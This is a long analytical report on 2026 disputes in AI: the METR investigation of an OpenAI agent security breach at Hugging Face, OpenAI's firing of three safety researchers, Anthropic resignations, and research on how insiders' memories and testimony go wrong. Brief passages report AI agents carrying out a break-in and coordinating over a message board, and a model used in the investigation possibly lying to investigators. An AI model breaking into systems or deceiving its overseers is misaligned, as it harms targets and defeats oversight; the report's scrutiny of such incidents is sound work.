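OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The question was sensible, and the answer was yes, but it was also the one most likely to shift some of the blame away from the company. The terms excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how serious the security breach was, and whether OpenAI's investigation and repairs were adequate.

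The investigators could describe the terms of their investigation in general language, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. One omission they noted concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. They also adjusted emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on drafts. OpenAI used their findings in its own report, which they did not see before it was published.

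### A good precedent or too restricted?

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI had given them access while it was still investigating. It provided more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and nine of its researchers talked to them at some length.

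Nolan reports that critics thought OpenAI had given METR too little time and access. flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a security blog post, objects to the whole arrangement. It calls access granted by the company under examination "depth on loan", and points out that the investigators had to ask for data because they could not look at OpenAI's systems directly.

The investigators' own report contains much of the best evidence for the critics' case. For the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They didn't get the larger set of nearly 1,200, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, until the third visit. They say each return visit greatly improved their understanding and led them to revise the report heavily. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have had a much poorer account, and nobody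 outside the company could have made it extend the visit.

They could not read millions of words in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Their conclusions about what the agents did are therefore more reliable than their conclusions about why, although the order of events supports their main finding on motive.

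Still, the right to redact did not keep the report from embarrassing OpenAI. The public learned the number of attackers from the investigators, not from the company. OpenAI set a good precedent by letting outsiders in early and letting them publish things it had left out, but its control over their dates, questions and visits would be a poor one, especially for a company with more to hide. METR also has a reason to praise the arrangement, since it can investigate AI companies only with their consent.

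### The firings and the first reports

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. More than a thousand AI company employees used the term in an open letter in July.

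OpenAI first said it fired the three because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The Journal reported that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Bloomberg added that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Neither report named the organisation.

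Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote that it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand transparency from the company. He was reacting to press reports, before any of the three researchers had given a full account.

### The letter and three different reasons

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three bodies that oversee safety at the company. In it they wrote that they had followed OpenAI's mission and "the working norms of the time". In separate posts on X, they gave quite different accounts of the reasons OpenAI had given for firing them. Few people who left the company before May 2024 had felt free to criticise it so soon after leaving.

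Korbak says OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He says nobody told him which messages were the problem or put anything in writing, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, and he had tried to follow the ones in place at the time.

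According to NPR, Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with people at other companies on a commitment to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch dangerous behaviour. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The dispute is probably about whether what he shared was still sensitive, as was the 2024 dispute over Aschenbrenner's document.

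Wang says OpenAI fired her for getting into an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department never removed it when she later asked. Messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

Wang's account involves no outside organisation. If it is right, the early reports that all three researchers had shared information with a safety group were wrong about her. OpenAI had worded its claim more carefully, telling the Journal that the researchers broke its rules on "accessing and handling" information, which would cover opening someone else's email.

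The researchers also answered two accusations that OpenAI had not made in public. They denied being behind an article in The Information on 1 September about a technique that might make OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had hurt their own work on monitoring, which is a fairly good argument against a deliberate leak. They also responded to a rumour inside the company about a "shared board-level memo". They said nobody had asked them about it and called it "a mistaken assumption", but did not explain what the memo was.

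They ended by recommending that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, stop developments that make its models harder to monitor, and tell employees clearly how they may work with outside safety groups.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded on 9 October. It wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added, in a passage quoted by Chan, that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

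The company said a little more to individual reporters. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident. These statements are hard to reconcile with Korbak's account, in which METR was the only reason he heard. Either OpenAI did not tell him everything when it fired him, or it settled on the wider explanation later. The words "went beyond" in the NPR statement suggest that contact with METR was at least part of the reason.

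OpenAI also gave NPR a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on 7 October, the day before the researchers posted their letter. The leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI's agreement with the recommendations makes it less likely that the company fired the three for holding those views. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July petition on pacing, and OpenAI is not known to have fired the others for signing. This counts against Wang's warning that anyone who raises concerns "could be next". It is weaker evidence on whether OpenAI punishes people for working closely with outsiders, because most of the 394 probably did not.

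The variety of reasons doesn't help much in deciding which side is right, because either an honest investigation or a search for pretexts could have turned up three unrelated breaches.

The most important disagreement is about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the researchers rely mostly on norms and on policies that were still changing. Both could be right if OpenAI had a clear general rule on confidential information but managers had informally allowed exceptions for METR. Korbak would then have broken the written policy while doing what his job required. Any instructions he received about METR would be very useful evidence, especially if they came from the people who later fired him.

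### What neither side has disclosed

By early December 2026 the following were still not public:

- the messages and materials that Korbak and Balesni sent to people outside OpenAI
- the text of the policies at the time, and any special rules for the METR investigation
- who carried out OpenAI's inquiry, when it started and what it found
- the other violations that OpenAI says it discovered
- whose email Wang opened and what was in it
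- what the board-level memo was
- how OpenAI treated other employees who had done similar things.

The researchers may not be able to fill many of these gaps. If they published their messages to prove that nothing in them was secret, they might strengthen OpenAI's case against them. Wang's account is the easiest to check without revealing secrets, because her requests to the IT department and her message to the executive should have dates. OpenAI could release these records or say that they do not exist.

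METR presumably has its own copies of what Korbak sent, so it could help a great deal in establishing what the messages contained. It declined to comment to NPR on the firings, but this is weak evidence about the messages, since METR may have promised OpenAI confidentiality and was hoping to work with the company again.

### What happened next

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member. OpenAI would probably not have signed with METR if it thought METR had behaved badly over the information it received, though it might still blame the employee who sent it.

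Their fear about access looks better founded. Altman had promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI linked the programme to a different set of commitments and did not mention the September pledge. This does not show that the firings caused the restrictions, because a company might well limit outsiders' access for security reasons. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase, so it may widen them.

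None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI, and the law probably gives little protection to employees who share information with a private organisation. Official inquiries may produce more evidence. In the same week as the firings, California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The Federal Trade Commission was also reported to be investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither inquiry is about the dismissals, but officials looking into the Hugging Face break-in may well ask for OpenAI's correspondence with METR, and much of that would have gone through Korbak.

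## Resignations from Anthropic in 2026

On 8 September 2026, about three weeks before the OpenAI firings became public, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Nobody disputes that he left by choice, and several colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he wrote, but people disagree about what his resignation was evidence of.

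### What Coxon claimed to have seen

Coxon explained himself in seven posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from huge amounts of text, so his job was to make models more capable rather than safer. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

Only a few of his sentences describe things he could have seen or heard, and he gave no names, dates or examples. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He said many people at OpenAI had not really grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

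The rest of what he wrote is forecast and opinion. He expected superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and called the race a "hubristic gamble". He thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI models. But he was more hopeful than the headlines suggested, writing that the Hugging Face break-in had made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down.

The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He was worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This is probably the most useful thing he told any interviewer, because it shows that he objected to the race itself and not to a broken rule or a hidden accident.

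He also said he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Readers could easily miss this, because Fortune ran an Associated Press story, Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), under a headline about what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab". *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, repeats a report that he joined in July, which would mean he stayed ten weeks at most. Four months is more likely, since Coxon gave that figure himself and it fits what he said about his shares. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests, and he left two months before that point. Either way, he had little time to learn how Anthropic's leaders talk in private.

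Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that people inside the companies now commonly used phrases such as "crunch time" and "endgame", and that humans could lose control of events by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. Old messages could confirm that people used these phrases, but not that the forecast is right. He compared the development of AI to the film *Terminator* in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*.

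Coxon does not appear to have testified to Congress. Rozen reported for Reuters that Coxon's posts drew in lawmakers who rarely take a forceful position on AI. But the speakers at a private briefing for senators arranged by Senator Bernie Sanders were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

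### "The world is in peril"

Mrinank Sharma had resigned from Anthropic seven months earlier, in February 2026. He had joined in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team. His farewell letter was full of poetry and much harder to interpret than Coxon's posts.

"The world is in peril," Sharma wrote, "and not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from "a whole series of interconnected crises". In *'A gamble with our lives'*, Hajdari later summarised the letter as a warning about grave and growing danger from AI, which makes the letter sound more similar to Coxon's thread than it was.

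Sharma also wrote about Anthropic itself. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

He was much better placed than Coxon to know this, because he worked on safety and had been there for years. But those passages don't mention any decision he thought was wrong. The pressures could have been anything from commercial deadlines to ordinary ambition. An example, such as a release that went ahead over his team's objections, would have given outsiders something to check.

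According to paddo, Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about one million for Sharma's resignation, and paddo thinks the replies from Coxon's colleagues caused the difference.

### What his colleagues agreed with

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one, as quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

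Hubinger agreed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. He did not agree that the company was acting irresponsibly, and his phrase "trying its best" suggests he thinks otherwise. His timescale was also longer than Coxon's, since a decade from 2026 extends well past the end of the 2020s.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, and his colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Marks wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he blamed the decision to keep building on commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Julie Steele, on OpenAI's safety team, also wrote that the industry needed to slow down.

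paddo counts Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the people who confirmed Coxon's account, because he called for "extreme caution". But Pachocki seems to have written this in a blog post two days before Coxon resigned, so it was probably not a reply.

The press quoted no Anthropic employee who publicly said Coxon was wrong. This is some evidence that he was right, because employees take little risk in defending their employer. But reporters were more likely to quote a colleague who agreed with him. The named sceptics worked elsewhere. One was Gary Marcus, who had defended Helen Toner in 2024 and said he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans.

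Anthropic did not directly answer Coxon's charge. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

Dario Amodei went further, calling in an essay on 12 September for AI companies to pace their work. A day later he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. paddo compares the essay with Coxon's thread and finds that they agree about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also thought a private company should not be making this choice, but Amodei was proposing that Anthropic set its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

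In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was a fair criticism in September, but Anthropic has done somewhat more since. In December its chief science officer published data on the company's pretraining progress to help AI companies agree on common limits (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). AI companies rarely share such data, so this is a real concession, though publishing it does not itself slow development.

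### The Pentagon and the share offering

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and said that markets, cooperation within the industry and work with government could reduce the harms. Michael was not a neutral observer, because the Pentagon was in a court fight with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. He told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

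David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's planned share offering must be paused until someone could investigate what The Next Web called "the claims of the whistleblower". Anthropic declined to comment.

It is hard to see what an investigator would have looked for, because Coxon had not accused Anthropic of hiding an accident, falsifying a test or misleading investors. An investigator could have asked executives how dangerous they thought their products were and compared their answers with what the company was telling investors. But Sacks could have demanded that comparison without Coxon, since Anthropic's leaders had been warning about catastrophe for years.

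The offering went ahead on 19 November, and no agency is known to have investigated Coxon's claims before then. Some reports had given mid-October as the earliest date, but no public evidence connects the delay with Coxon.

### Was he a whistleblower?

People who leave a company in protest may disclose a fact that the company had kept from outsiders, or dissent from a policy that outsiders already know about. Outsiders can check whether a disclosure is true, but they have to decide for themselves whether a dissenter's objection is a good one. Kelsey Piper's articles on OpenAI's exit agreements were a disclosure, because the public had not known about the threat to employees' equity.

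Coxon's thread was mostly dissent rather than disclosure. It was already public knowledge that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build more powerful AI, and Anthropic had openly defended its reasons for taking part. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people had said much the same before. The fear was also public. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from AI at 5%.

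His claim that executives say one thing to the press and another in private comes closest to disclosure. If it is true, the public did not fully know it. But he gives no name or quotation, so nobody can check it.

paddo argues that Hubinger's reply turned the resignation into a disclosure. There is something to this, because the person in charge of the problem admitted that Anthropic had no plan for it and was not clearly on course to get one. That told outsiders more about Anthropic than anything in Coxon's thread. But Hubinger disclosed it, not Coxon, and he still works there.

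Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower" in the headline of an article in which he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. Sacks used the word too, and it appears in the web address of Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. The word usually means someone who reveals wrongdoing that an organisation is hiding, so it leads people to expect secret evidence. Coxon offered none, and is better described as a dissenter. His warning is no less important for that, since a known policy can be far more dangerous than a hidden breach of the rules.

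### Do executives fear more than they admit?

Coxon claimed that executives fear a catastrophe and that they play this down in public. Hubinger and Marks provide good support for the first claim, at least at Anthropic. They know their colleagues, and they signed their names to something that could have embarrassed their employer shortly before it sold shares to the public.

The second claim is much harder to establish, and it fits some executives better than others. Hajdari notes that Amodei had warned in January of a "totalitarian nightmare" and later wrote that superintelligence would "test us as a species", while Sam Altman's public tone was more measured. If Amodei is frightened in private, he has been open about it in public. A private message in which Altman gave a high chance of extinction would support Coxon much more strongly.

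Most public behaviour doesn't show how worried an executive is. An executive who is terrified but thinks a rival would be worse will keep building AI, and so will one who isn't worried. When Kaplan writes of "our uncertainties about alignment", he may be understating a serious fear, or he may simply be describing what he thinks.

Dated messages or board papers would be far better evidence, especially if they recorded a named executive's estimate of the risk from about the time that executive spoke to the press or investors. A private estimate well above the public one would confirm Coxon's claim for that person. Matching estimates would count against it, as would messages in which executives treated talk of extinction as useful publicity. Anthropic could test Marks's claim about seniority with an anonymous staff survey.

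Anthropic's share prospectus is also worth comparing with such documents. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out that the company had to describe its risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, so they have a reason to be careful. But prospectuses list many unlikely risks, so a paragraph on extinction would not by itself show that anyone at Anthropic expected it. The private documents needed for the comparison may become public only through a lawsuit, as Greg Brockman's journal did.

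### Restraint, candour or marketing

Some readers took the resignation to show that even a company founded on safety cannot restrain itself. The campaign group Public Citizen used it to argue that voluntary slowdowns "are not enough" and that Congress must act. The Next Web called the situation "a trap", in which everyone sees the danger and nobody thinks they can stop alone. As more concrete evidence, it cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to abandon a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. Coxon had not yet joined Anthropic, so his statement that he had seen no compromise on safety does not cover that decision.

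The same article praised Hubinger for his honesty, and Anthropic's spokesperson also presented the company's warnings as proof of its openness. But an honest company can still be reckless. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from inside Anthropic more shocking than the resignation and treated Hubinger's admission as an accusation against the company.

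Huamani notes that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt" and told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. However, he kept his OpenAI equity, so he still had a stake in the industry. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post. This shows that he had planned the publicity, but not that he was trying to help either company.

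Marketing explains Hubinger's reply even less well. A company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to advertise that it had no plan for controlling its future products. Anthropic's offering still broke records (Roose and Newton, *Machine Gods*, 2026), but investors may have bought the shares despite the warnings.

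## Why insiders' accounts of the same event differ

People who lived through the same crisis can contradict one another without anyone lying. At least six causes of disagreement turn up in the seven episodes:

- People had different access to events. Gebru had to answer objections to her paper that her manager could read to her but not send, so she and Google's executives were working from different information.
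- Several people relied on one informant. Much of what Sutskever told OpenAI's directors about Altman in 2023 came from Mira Murati, who was also talking to them herself.
- Memories differ. Dario Amodei's notes describe Altman accusing him of plotting a coup in 2020, while Altman remembers complaining only of "political behavior".
- Contracts and lawyers keep some people quiet. Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees who had signed its exit agreement could lose their equity for criticising the company.
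- Money and rivalry give people reasons to tell a story one way. When Musk testified against Altman and Brockman in 2026, he owned a competitor of the company they ran.
- People use the same word for different things. OpenAI and the safety researchers it fired in October 2026 do not seem to agree on what it means to fire someone over safety.

It helps to know why the accounts differ. Two people who saw different parts of an event may both be right, and their accounts are more useful together. If both heard the same thing from the same colleague, the second account adds little to the first. If a contract prevents critics from speaking, their accounts will be missing no matter how carefully a reader weighs the others.

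### What counts as safety, or as a lie

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired him and his colleagues for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", Chan reported. OpenAI answered that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Both statements could be sincere. OpenAI was denying that it had punished anyone for raising a concern, while Balesni was talking about his work, which included sharing material with people at other companies. If OpenAI fired him for sharing too much, it fired him for something he considered safety work and the company considered a breach of trust. His messages could show what he shared, but they wouldn't settle which description is fairer.

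The word "lying" also causes confusion. Altman denied lying, while his directors complained about a lack of candour, and a chief executive can lack candour just by leaving something out. But this difference in wording can't explain their dispute over whether he falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board.

### John Dean and the tapes

In June 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, told a Senate committee about White House meetings on the Watergate cover-up, the effort to hide the White House's links to a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices. He had kept no diary and used newspaper clippings to jog his memory, yet his statement ran to 245 pages. Some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then learned that Nixon had secretly recorded conversations in his office. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared the testimony with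 transcripts of two of the meetings.

John Dean's account of the first meeting, on 15 September 1972, was mostly wrong. He said Nixon began by asking him to sit down, told him that the chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, had kept him posted, and praised his work. Nixon said none of this at the start of the meeting, though he offered some praise later. Dean also claimed to have warned that the cover-up might unravel, but he had in fact assured Nixon that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Neisser thinks Dean was describing the meeting as he wished it had gone.

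John Dean remembered the first hour of the second meeting, on 21 March 1973, much better, when he was mostly delivering a report he had prepared. He forgot almost everything after Haldeman came in. During that meeting Nixon repeatedly said that he could get a million dollars to pay off the burglars. Dean remembered the remark but placed it in a meeting eight days earlier. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) quote Dean's claim that he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman as he said it. The transcript of the earlier meeting contains no such remark.

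Still, John Dean was right about the things that mattered most. Nixon knew about the cover-up, wanted it to succeed and was willing to pay for silence. Neisser argued that Dean had merged many similar experiences into a few scenes, so what he remembered as one conversation stood for many. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for such memories.

This gives some support to Toner's claim that the directors fired Altman over "a pattern of behavior", because a witness can be wrong about dates and words and still be right about how someone usually behaved. But John Dean was in the room with Nixon, while the directors learned of several incidents from other people. Neisser's finding supports Murati's account more than theirs, because she was describing her own dealings with Altman.

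One man's testimony can't show how common such errors are, and Neisser guessed that ambition had made John Dean's distortions worse than most people's. Dean's accuracy about Nixon also doesn't show that he was accurate about himself. According to History News Network, critics later accused the historian Stanley Kutler of editing Watergate transcripts in a way that made Dean look less involved in the cover-up than he was. Neisser had used a different set of transcripts, so the dispute doesn't affect his comparison.

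### Ten years of memories of 11 September

A much larger study, *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015), followed ordinary people. Within about ten days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the researchers asked people around the United States six questions about how they had heard the news, such as where they were, what they were doing and whom they first talked to. They repeated the survey roughly one, three and ten years after the attacks, and 202 people completed all four surveys.

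After 11 months, only 63% of the answers matched what people had written at first. The figure fell another seven percentage points by the third year and then hardly changed. Nearly everyone still had a detailed story after ten years. Average confidence stayed above four out of five, and in the final survey people's confidence had almost no relationship to how consistent their answers were.

People also tended to repeat their mistakes. One participant first reported learning of the attacks from the *Today Show*, then said in all three later surveys that a girl had come into the room with the news. The researchers can't be sure that the first answer was correct, so they measured consistency instead of accuracy. But an answer given in the first days is much more likely to be right than a different one given a year later.

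Facts about the attacks themselves were different, because people could be reminded of them. Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which showed where President Bush was when he heard the news, came out shortly before the third survey. Among people who saw it, the share who knew where Bush had been rose from 59% to 90%. The share also rose among people who hadn't seen the film, perhaps because the scene was widely discussed.

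Documents can probably do the same for executives. Musk and Altman can reread their emails from 2017, so they have a good chance of getting the contents right. An early mistake about an unrecorded conversation may survive every later retelling, because there is no record to check it against. Korbak posted his account only about a week after the meeting at which OpenAI fired him, so it is better evidence of what he heard there than anything he might say in court in 2028.

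### Knowing how it ended

People also find it hard to forget an outcome once they know it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some got no ending, while others got one of four endings, which Fischhoff presented as true although three of them were false. Everyone then estimated from the description how likely each ending had been.

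In one group, students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, reporting an ending made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The endings also changed which details seemed important. Students who thought the British had won paid more attention to a line about British officers learning caution.

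In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending. The average rise was still 9.2 points. In the third, students guessed how other people who did not know the ending would answer, and the rise was 8.7 points. Fischhoff also describes a study of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. People predicted what would happen on the trips, and afterwards they remembered giving higher chances than they had to things they believed had happened.

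Attempts to repeat the 1975 results have had mixed success. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect. FORRT's record of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists that success and two failures. In *Hindsight Bias* (2012), Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on the subject and report findings of the bias in areas as different as medical diagnosis and labour disputes. The general effect therefore seems real, although its size in any one setting is uncertain.

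Hindsight affects several of the AI cases. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. This looks like an obvious warning after the Hugging Face break-in, but it may have seemed much less important at the time, among everything else the company was monitoring. Anthropic's success makes its founders' departure from OpenAI seem more planned than it may have felt in 2020.

Hindsight bias can also make testimony more believable when the testimony runs against it. Sutskever said he had not expected OpenAI's employees to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's dismissal. When he said this, he knew that almost all of them had threatened to quit, which would have encouraged him to remember expecting trouble. His account is therefore probably true.

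### Executives preparing for a trial

None of this research involved executives in a lawsuit. The people who answered questions about 11 September had nothing to gain from their answers, and Fischhoff's students were reading about strangers. John Dean's testimony is a closer comparison, though only a single case, because he had taken part in a crime and was testifying about powerful former colleagues.

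Executives can check their memories against years of messages, and they know that the other side has those messages too. But they also spend far more time going over their stories, often with lawyers who want to win. In the 11 September study, people who talked more about the attacks during the first three years were more confident in their personal memories, but those memories were no more consistent. A witness who has rehearsed for weeks may likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

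The questions lawyers ask may also affect insiders' accounts. *Musk v. Altman* depended largely on what people had intended, believed and understood. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* describes an earlier experiment in which some people answered questions about their thoughts and feelings just after an event. They later remembered fewer objective details, and added more interpretation, than people who had answered questions about what they saw and heard.

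Cross-examination is an imperfect remedy. Senator Howard Baker repeatedly pressed John Dean for the exact words Nixon had used in September 1972. Dean was careful at first and admitted that he couldn't recall one statement. Under more pressure, he agreed that a compliment he had attributed to Nixon was close to the exact language, though it was nothing like the transcript. Neisser thinks the questioning may have made Dean more credible overall. Jurors watching Altman or Murati would have had the same difficulty telling whether a witness was precise because of a good memory or because a lawyer had pushed for precision.

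The finding that sincere people make confident mistakes, often in their own favour, applies to executives too. But the 63% figure can't be used to estimate how often executives misremember conversations, because the survey asked about small personal details. A chief executive may remember very well what he told a director about a colleague's job. The research also does not show how often executives lie.

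### Three witnesses or one

The number of people who make a claim matters much less than how they learned it. The following hypothetical figures illustrate this.

Suppose three witnesses each say that a chief executive lied, and each is three times as likely to say so if he lied as if he didn't. If they reached that view independently, the ratios multiply, and 3 × 3 × 3 gives 27 to 1 in favour of the claim. Now suppose two of them are only repeating the first. They believe her, so they would repeat her story whether or not it was true, and each contributes a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is then 3 × 1 × 1, or 3 to 1.

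The difference can decide the question for a reader who starts out doubtful:

| Odds before hearing the witnesses | Three independent witnesses | Three witnesses with one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (50% likely) | 27 to 1 (96%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| 1 to 4 (20% likely) | 27 to 4 (87%) | 3 to 4 (43%) |

Something similar happened with the claim that Altman misrepresented legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo. Three people made it, but Sutskever heard it from Murati, and McCauley probably did too. Murati's screenshots make her claim stronger than her word alone, so 3 may be too low, but her evidence should still count only once.

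Sutskever did not notice the problem at the time. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says of Altman's position on the safety review, "back then, I thought I knew it." People who think they know something will pass it on as their own knowledge.

Claims also become weaker evidence as people pass them along. The story that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out went from Brad Lightcap to Murati, from Murati to Sutskever, and from Sutskever to the board. Suppose Lightcap would tell the story 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, which again gives a ratio of 3, and that each person who repeats it has a one in ten chance of reversing it. The ratio falls to about 2.2 when Murati repeats the story and about 1.8 when Sutskever does. Even if everyone had been honest, the story would have been weak evidence by the time it reached the directors.

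Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among top executives. This is almost certainly a mistake for Altman, whom she blamed for chaos according to other coverage of her testimony. Musk had left the board years before the events she was describing.

The general charge against Altman is better supported than some of the specific allegations. Murati testified from her own experience that he had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, and Sutskever had heard him make conflicting promises. These are separate firsthand accounts, although Murati and Sutskever had discussed Altman for a long time and may have influenced each other.

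Altman's supporters need the same scrutiny. More than 700 employees signed the letter demanding his return, but few had seen the evidence against him, many had money at stake in the same share sale, and they could all see their colleagues signing. Their signatures are strong evidence of how much trouble the board was in, but much weaker evidence of Altman's honesty than 700 independent opinions would be.

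### Silence and self-interest

Legal advice, like contracts, can keep insiders silent. In the deposition, Sutskever's lawyer told him not to say how much he thought his OpenAI equity was worth when the board fired Altman. "I have to obey my attorney," he said. He did testify that he was not worried about losing the equity that weekend, but this is hard to interpret without the figure. Readers cannot infer the amount from his refusal, because his lawyer had objected that the value was private and irrelevant.

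Fear can keep employees silent even when no contract or lawyer is involved. According to Forlini, the researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 wrote that talk about their dismissal was making current employees "afraid to speak". If they are right, the colleagues who could best explain how the company applied its rules on sensitive information are among the least likely to do so publicly.

Self-interest is easier to allow for, since readers can usually see what a speaker stands to gain. But both sides in these disputes generally have something to gain, so self-interest is rarely a reason to believe one over the other. Statements that hurt the person making them are more useful, such as Toner's admission that the directors had not heard Altman's side.

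### Does this excuse deception?

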